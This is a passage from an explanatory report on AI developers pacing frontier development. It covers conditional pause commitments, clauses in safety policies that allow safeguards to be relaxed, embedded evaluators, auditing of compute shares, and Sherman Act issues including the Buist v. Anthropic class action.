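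The six-week delay is about a fifth of the average lag of Chinese developers, and a larger part of the usual gap between American developers. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected a short delay to cost the company much.

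Neither company promised a competitor that it would pause, so either could resume without breaking an agreement. This keeps the legal risk low, but no competitor had to do anything in return.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. They did not promise to slow AI development. The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most safety know-how, because a leak would help attackers before defenders had changed their systems. But if two companies found these weaknesses independently, an outsider may soon do the same without any leak.

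### Commitments that depend on competitors

Some developers have said in advance how they would respond to what other developers do. Felstead reports that the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects on society, wrote that it expects the company would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The institute thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part.

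Safety policies can also allow a developer to lower its standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the reduction and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in 2025, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate.

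Such a clause works like a mild trigger strategy among members of a consortium. A company that cuts corners can expect its competitors to relax too, so it gains less, and careful companies lose less from their caution. In the two-firm example, this lowers *c* and raises *b*, which makes cooperation easier.

Outsiders can also trigger the clause, and the threat that members will relax their safeguards may not deter them. An outsider near the frontier that never had strong safeguards loses little when members relax theirs. If every member then kept its safeguards only slightly above the outsider's, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all. Distillation makes this more likely because it can give an outsider strong capabilities without the original model's safeguards.

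The reasoning behind such clauses applies better to misuse than to loss of control. If a freely available model already explains how to carry out an attack, one company's refusal to explain it prevents less harm. But every additional careless developer adds to the risk that one of them loses control of its own model. A consortium could therefore let members relax safeguards against misuse that an outsider has made pointless, but keep its rules on control of their own models whatever outsiders do.

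### Checking whether a company keeps its word

A conditional promise works only if others can see whether the condition holds. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees and would check training methods as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR had such access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

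Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could shorten the time a company can race in secret. But METR now works inside two competing companies, and its staff could carry capability know-how from one to the other without sharing any documents, because they know which methods worked. The agreements need to limit what evaluators may pass on without stopping them from reporting a danger that both companies share.

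Evaluators also need something to measure, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. The company would record every job its chips run, including the hours used, the user and the data. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, counting work that makes models more capable as capability work even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

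In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its computing power for capability work and about a fifth to serve customers, while a company that is pacing uses 20% and 51%. Slowing down this way costs less than leaving chips idle, because the company can sell the computing power it no longer uses for research.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could rent computing power that doesn't appear in its records, or label capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

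If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capability work might be using 26%. Under the rule that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead, cutting the share from 66% to 20% shortens the expected lead by about 5.6 months, and the hidden 6% restores 1.2 months. The rule describes total computing power, so these estimates are rough. The hidden gain is small compared with the slowdown, but it could matter between American developers that are only a few months apart.

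The company would also describe around 30 of its other research projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. If 10% of that computing power were really going to capability work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 5%, the chance would be 79%. Somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

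Frequent reports would help deter cheating. A firm that values a dollar of profit next year at 80 cents values a dollar two weeks from now at more than 99 cents. Cooperation needed a δ of 0.98 in the repeated-game example with outsiders and false alarms. Fortnightly reports would therefore be enough if each were as accurate as that example assumes.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

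Felstead compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low. If the companies sign a joint agreement, a court might hold it illegal per se. A middle version, in which each company has its own contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend. But a failed test at one company would still stop work at another, so a court could infer an agreement between competitors from the separate contracts.

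Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public. AI developers could argue that their products might cause catastrophic harm to people who never bought them. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to risk years of litigation.

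The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later broadened, gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. If members notify the authorities in time and still lose a lawsuit, they generally pay actual damages instead of triple damages. A joint project to develop safety tests could qualify. But the Act doesn't protect agreements to divide up markets, and it allows limits on members' other research only in narrow cases. The Act therefore does little to protect a pacing agreement, and Holland & Knight calls its protection partial.

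Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies objected, among other things, that the guidelines used outdated methods of analysis and offered safe harbours (conditions under which companies needn't fear prosecution) with no basis in the statutes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the agencies also faulted the guidelines for not addressing technologies such as AI.

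The agencies didn't replace the guidelines when they withdrew them. In February 2026, ProMarket reported, they opened an inquiry into new ones, with emerging technologies among the topics. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a safety agreement, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

### Buist v. Anthropic

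On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, in federal court in San Francisco. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this reduces the value of the subscriptions. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They also hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

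The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They also argue that the coordination began earlier, citing the employees' July statement, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

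The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported.

The public record may not prove an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. "Dario is right" includes no speed, date or model, and Google's releases that autumn don't suggest it had promised to hold back. Lehane's remark that three of the companies had been talking for weeks is more useful to the plaintiffs. If the case goes forward, they may be able to demand records of those talks.

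SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to private arbitration, but the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). On 19 November, Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) still described the main question, whether developers may agree to slow down, as open.

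That month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits made the opposite demand, suing five developers under California law to stop them from developing more advanced models. A court order to stop would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be following the order rather than an agreement among themselves.

### How the law weakens an agreement

Antitrust law creates difficulties for several of the devices that help consortia and cartels last.

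| Device | How it helps | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on speed or output | Members know what they have promised | A court may condemn it per se |
| Dividing up markets | Members gain less by racing one another | Illegal per se when it serves no wider lawful project |
| Jointly refusing to deal with a cheater | Cheating costs more | Courts usually treat boycotts by competitors as illegal per se |
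| Compensation from a member that breaks the rules | Members can settle small violations | The payments help to prove an agreement on output |
| A shared auditor | Members notice cheating sooner | The audits may help to prove or carry out an illegal agreement |
| Benefits for members only | Outsiders have a reason to join | Risky if outsiders can't compete without them |

Felstead points out that a pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and penalise defectors, but that each of these steps also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

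Antitrust law makes it risky for a consortium to punish cheating with a boycott. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* warns that courts usually condemn boycotts per se, although they have treated some professional rules more leniently. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying group's expulsion of a member wasn't illegal per se unless the group had market power or controlled something competitors needed. A consortium would probably face less legal risk if it stopped testing a cheater's models than if it persuaded chipmakers or cloud companies to cut the cheater off.

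The main threat in the repeated game, returning to full speed when another company cheats, is lawful, however, because a company that does so is simply competing. Companies may also watch one another and slow down independently, as long as they have no agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing this way, by observing each other's progress and reacting to it. Real developers could try the same if each published its own pacing policy and independent evaluators reported whether the developer was following it.

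Without an agreement, though, companies can't settle what counts as pacing or safely explain their plans to one another, and small misunderstandings are harder to clear up. The Buist plaintiffs treat a public proposal and public replies as a contract, so until the court rules, a company takes some risk even by publishing an offer to slow down if others do.

### The case for and against a safe harbour

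Supporters of legal protection argue that uncertainty already prevents useful work. Just Security describes a situation in which researchers find a flaw that may also affect a competitor's models, but their lawyers can't approve a direct call to the competitor because the law is too unclear. A long legal review can discourage the researchers from asking, while an attacker may need only days to exploit the flaw. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how developers can cooperate on safety standards.

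*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes a similar case for joint testing and pooled resources. A related proposal in Lawfare would have Congress create a safe harbour for safety work, perhaps modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the state lawmakers who led the writing of three AI safety laws called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

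Opponents say developers don't need protection from antitrust law for legitimate safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit such work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Companies can also describe a planned project to the department and ask whether it would object.

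Other critics suspect the companies' motives. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

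Part of the dispute comes from using "safety cooperation" for very different things. Kanter's argument is convincing for threat reports and joint tests, which the law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers lawful, according to Legal 500. But the firm thinks the rule of reason is a weak defence for an agreement to slow innovation. Lehane may have been right that OpenAI needed no waiver for its current talks, and Amodei was right that some conversations about the pace of development would need one.

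Senators tried to include an AI antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable. An exemption limited to those topics would reduce leakage by making it easier to share evidence of distillation, but it wouldn't permit an agreement on the speed of development. AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

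It is reasonable to suspect a cartel, because an agreement to hold back models could raise profits whether or not it made anyone safer. If companies only agreed to delay releases, customers would wait for better products while the race continued in private. An agreement would be harder to abuse, and would do more for safety and less for profits, if it limited capability research, let outside evaluators check the limit and left companies free to compete on price. An antitrust safe harbour could require those conditions and expire unless Congress renewed it.

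A law that set the pace of AI development would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. It would also bind American developers that refuse to join a consortium, which no private agreement can do. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that established companies would write the rules and that nobody would watch the regulator, as Freedom Bunker reported. An American law also wouldn't slow Chinese developers, though chip controls would still limit them.
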